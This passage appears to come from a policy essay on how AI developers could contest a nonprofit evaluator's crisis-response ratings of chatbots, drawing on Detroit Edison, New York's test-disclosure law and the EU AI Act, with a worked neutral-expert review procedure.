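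The Supreme Court overturned the order. Justice Stewart, writing for the majority, accepted that the company had a strong interest in secrecy and found the Board's restrictions too weak to protect it. The union was not a party to the company's court challenge, so a court might have been unable to punish it for breaking the restrictions. The union could also have leaked the questions by accident. The majority saw no reason in labour policy to put the tests at such risk. It also held that the company could insist on employees' consent before releasing their scores. Justice White dissented and would have let the Board weigh the competing interests.

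The Court sent the case back without itself requiring the use of the psychologist, so the decision does not establish that an expert is always enough. It also does not bind a private evaluator, which has no duty to bargain with the companies it rates, but its reasoning about promises still applies. A developer's promise not to use the items offers little protection unless the evaluator could detect a breach and penalize the developer for it. For example, if Google's crisis responses improved after its staff had read the prompts, the institute would have difficulty proving why.

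The psychologist in the company's offer would have advised the union rather than decided the case. A developer could similarly hire its own clinician, who would sign a contract with the evaluator and read every item. The clinician would have a motive to look hard for faults, while a neutral reviewer might not. But others would have little reason to believe an expert hired by one side, and the evaluator could still reject the clinician's objections. The developer's clinician is therefore better suited to finding items to dispute than to settling the dispute, which a neutral expert would do better.

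### New York's law on admission tests

New York required much more disclosure for university admission tests. Under a state law passed in 1979 and in effect from January 1980, test companies had to file the questions, correct answers and scoring rules with the state within 30 days of releasing the results. Test takers could then obtain the questions and their own answers. The law covered only questions that counted toward the score, so companies could keep trying out new ones in secret.

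Students turned out to be good at finding mistakes in test questions. In March 1981 the College Board raised about 240,000 scores on the PSAT, a preliminary version of its admission test, after a Florida student named Daniel Lowen showed that the official answer to one question was wrong. The question had passed the test makers' own review. It asked how many faces remain visible when a pyramid with a square base and one with a triangular base are joined along matching triangles. The two solids have nine faces in total, and joining them hides two, so the official answer was seven. But two pairs of neighbouring faces each form a single flat face, so the correct answer is five.

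The Association of American Medical Colleges sued to keep its medical school test exempt from the law, arguing that it needed to reuse questions. A federal judge ruled in 1990 that copyright law overrode the duty to disclose. An appeals court reversed that ruling in 1991 because a trial was needed to decide whether disclosure was fair use.

A rule like New York's suits a test maker that can write a new test for every sitting, as the institute probably could. Until it does, Google has less right to see the institute's questions than a 17-year-old who took an admission test in New York in 1980 had to see that test's questions.

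### What the EU AI Act gives a developer

In the European Union, the evaluator can be a public authority. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission may evaluate a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do many different tasks, when the provider has not supplied enough information to assess its compliance with the law. The Commission may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of scientific experts. It may appoint independent experts to carry out the work.

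The provider (the Act's term for the developer) gets these rights at each stage:

| Stage | What the provider gets |
|---|---|
| Before a request for access | Possibly a "structured dialogue" about its own tests and safeguards, if the Commission chooses to hold one |
| Request for access | The legal basis, the purpose, the reasons, the deadline and the fines for refusing |
| Before a measure against it | Normally at least ten working days to respond, except in urgent cases |
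| When the Commission takes the measure | The exact grounds, and information about how to appeal and by when |
| Before a fine | The Commission's preliminary findings and a chance to answer them |
| After a fine | Review by the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it |

The ten days come from an older product safety regulation, which Article 94 extends to these providers. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the Act offers far more formal protection than any private evaluator.

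Article 92 does not give the provider a right to see the test items. The provider might request them under the general EU right to see one's own file, but that right is subject to confidentiality, and the Commission could argue that disclosure would spoil the next test. If a fine rested on 40 failed prompts, a court might well find that the provider could not defend itself without some access to them. Letting an expert bound to secrecy see the items would be an obvious compromise, as in Detroit.

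The Commission's draft implementing rules for evaluations would let it inspect a model's weights and hosting infrastructure and obtain any level of access that the provider gives its own employees. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed this in its April comments on the draft because tests through an API cannot reveal every systemic risk. With access to the weights, the Commission could also run a model on machines it controls, so the provider wouldn't receive the prompts during the test.

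Google cannot use these rights against the institute, because the Act regulates the Commission's evaluations and not a nonprofit's opinions. But an evaluator could easily adopt the ten-working-day period and the duty to give exact grounds.

### Forty disputed failures

Suppose an evaluator sends a chatbot 250 crisis messages and judges 210 of the answers suitable, a score of 84% against a threshold of 95%. The developer contests all 40 failures. It hasn't seen the items, but it has a table listing each item's code number, its category, and the results for the chatbot and two rival products. The developer claims that eight items are defective because all three products failed them.

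A neutral expert could settle the dispute as follows:

1. The evaluator and the developer agree on the expert, the grading rule and the way to recalculate the score before the expert sees anything.
2. The expert receives the eight named items, a random 12 of the other 32 failures, and a random 30 of the 210 passes, all in mixed order and without the original marks.
3. For each one, the expert decides whether the item is fair and whether the answer passes.
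4. The evaluator removes defective items from the test, corrects wrong marks and recalculates the score.
5. It publishes the correction without the items.

The sample should include passes as well as failures, because a careless grader probably makes mistakes in both directions and reviewing failures alone can only raise the score.

Suppose five of the eight named items are defective, the chatbot's answer to a sixth should have passed, and the other two are fair failures. The expert upholds 11 of the 12 randomly chosen failures and changes the other to a pass. One of the 30 passes should have been a failure. Removing the five defective items leaves 245 in the test.

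| Method of recalculation | Suitable answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original result (250 items) | 210 | 84.0% |
| Correct the errors found among failures only | 212 | 86.5% |
| Correct all the errors found | 211 | 86.1% |
| Also apply the sample's error rates to the unread answers | 206.7 | 84.4% |

The last row assumes that the unread answers were marked wrongly at the same rate as the sampled ones. At one wrong mark in 12, the 32 failures would include about 2.7 errors, and at one in 30, the 210 passes would include seven. The estimate is close to the original score because the mistakes that favoured the chatbot nearly cancel those that hurt it. It is uncertain because it depends on only two errors, one in each sample. The evaluator should publish 86.1% as the corrected score and give the estimate beside it.

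The rating does not change under any of these methods. The expert has confirmed 14 fair failures: two among the named items, 11 among the random failures and one among the sampled passes. Even if every unread answer were suitable, the chatbot could pass at most 231 of the 245 items, or 94.3%. If the expert had confirmed only 12, the maximum would have been 95.1%, and the evaluator would have needed to send more failures for review.

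The published correction could be short: "An independent reviewer examined 50 of 250 answers. We withdrew five faulty items and corrected three marks. The score rises from 84.0% to 86.1%, and the rating is unchanged." The evaluator could also publish the five withdrawn items, since it won't use them again. That would help other evaluators avoid the same mistakes and let readers judge whether the faults were honest mistakes, as the evaluator claims.

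### When a panel should decide

This procedure depends on the evaluator being willing to accept the expert's verdict. A panel would be useful when the evaluator refuses, or when the dispute is about something an expert in child psychology can't settle, such as whether the evaluator tested the right product or whether 95% is a reasonable threshold. The panel might include a clinician, a statistician and a lawyer, none of whom work for either side.

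The panel would need two different remedies. If the evaluator marked July's answers wrongly, the panel should order a correction based on the saved answers, because a retest in October would show only how the product behaves in October. If the developer has since fixed the product, the panel should leave the July finding in place because it was right at the time, but a retest would show parents whether the warning still applies. If the evaluator has no reliable record of the answers, neither a correction nor a retest can support the July finding, and the panel should order the evaluator to withdraw it.

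No company can force the institute to appear before a panel, so the institute would have to publish standing terms under which it accepts the panel's decisions. The institute can't force Google to hand over evidence either, so a developer that wanted to use those terms would have to disclose the dates, accounts and results of its own tests. A developer could still refuse and complain to reporters instead, but any claim that nobody could check the rating would then be harder to take seriously.

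*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a permanent body with more power, an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the board that oversees accounting firms in the United States. The body could take evaluators' funding and independence into account and might also hear appeals. It suits firms that companies hire better than a nonprofit that publishes ratings without permission, because the nonprofit could keep publishing after losing accreditation. The paper also recommends giving companies structured opportunities to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions.

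### Cost, delay, bias and leaks

The review would cost far less than a lawsuit like Suzuki's, even if it covered all 250 items. If two experts each spend ten minutes on each of the 50 items, the work takes about 17 hours and costs roughly $4,200 at $250 an hour. Reading all 250 items would cost about $21,000.

The evaluator could ask the developer for a deposit and return it if the score moves by two points or more. In the example, the score rises by 2.1 points, so the developer would get its deposit back even though the rating stays the same. A deposit this small would not stop a company the size of Google from contesting every bad rating. A more effective rule is to allow one challenge per rating and require the developer to name the items it disputes within ten working days.

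The delay a review causes can matter more than its cost. If a review holds up a warning for two months, children keep using a product that the evaluator believes is dangerous. But publishing a wrong rating before review can do damage that a later correction won't undo. The evaluator can choose between these risks by looking at how far the product's score is from the threshold. When a product misses the threshold by 37 points, as AI Overview did, the evaluator should publish on schedule and review any challenge afterwards. When two or three answers determine the result, the expert should read everything before publication.

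A neutral expert may not stay neutral. Few people know enough about both teenage psychology and chatbots, and many of them will want research money or a job from an AI company. Developers will bring more disputes than any single evaluator, so an expert who wants repeat work has a reason to please them. The two sides could each strike names from a list of experts, then draw one by lot from the rest. Brundage and colleagues suggest "cooling-off periods" between jobs in industry and in auditing, in both directions. The cooling-off period could match *PNAS*'s 48 months, though this might leave very few names on the list.

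Paying experts from a common fund would weaken the link between their income and any one company. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pool money for outside assessments and that their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, get the fund started. A report by the Forum (2025) describes its members as using such assessments "where appropriate", so letting it also choose the experts would be unwise. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) instead proposes a separate organisation to handle accreditation and funding, which could keep companies out of individual appointments. But that organisation would need its own protection from company influence if most of its money still came from them.

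Finally, the expert may leak the items. The contract should include a financial penalty, since the Supreme Court found the restrictions on Detroit Edison's union too hard to enforce. The expert can also read the items on the evaluator's premises without taking notes home. The evaluator could give each reader slightly different wording to identify who leaked an item that appeared on the web, but this would not reveal a private conversation with a developer's engineer. It is safer to assume that the 50 items are no longer secret and write replacements. The evaluator could then publish the old items with the answers and both sets of marks, so that others can challenge the expert's work as well.
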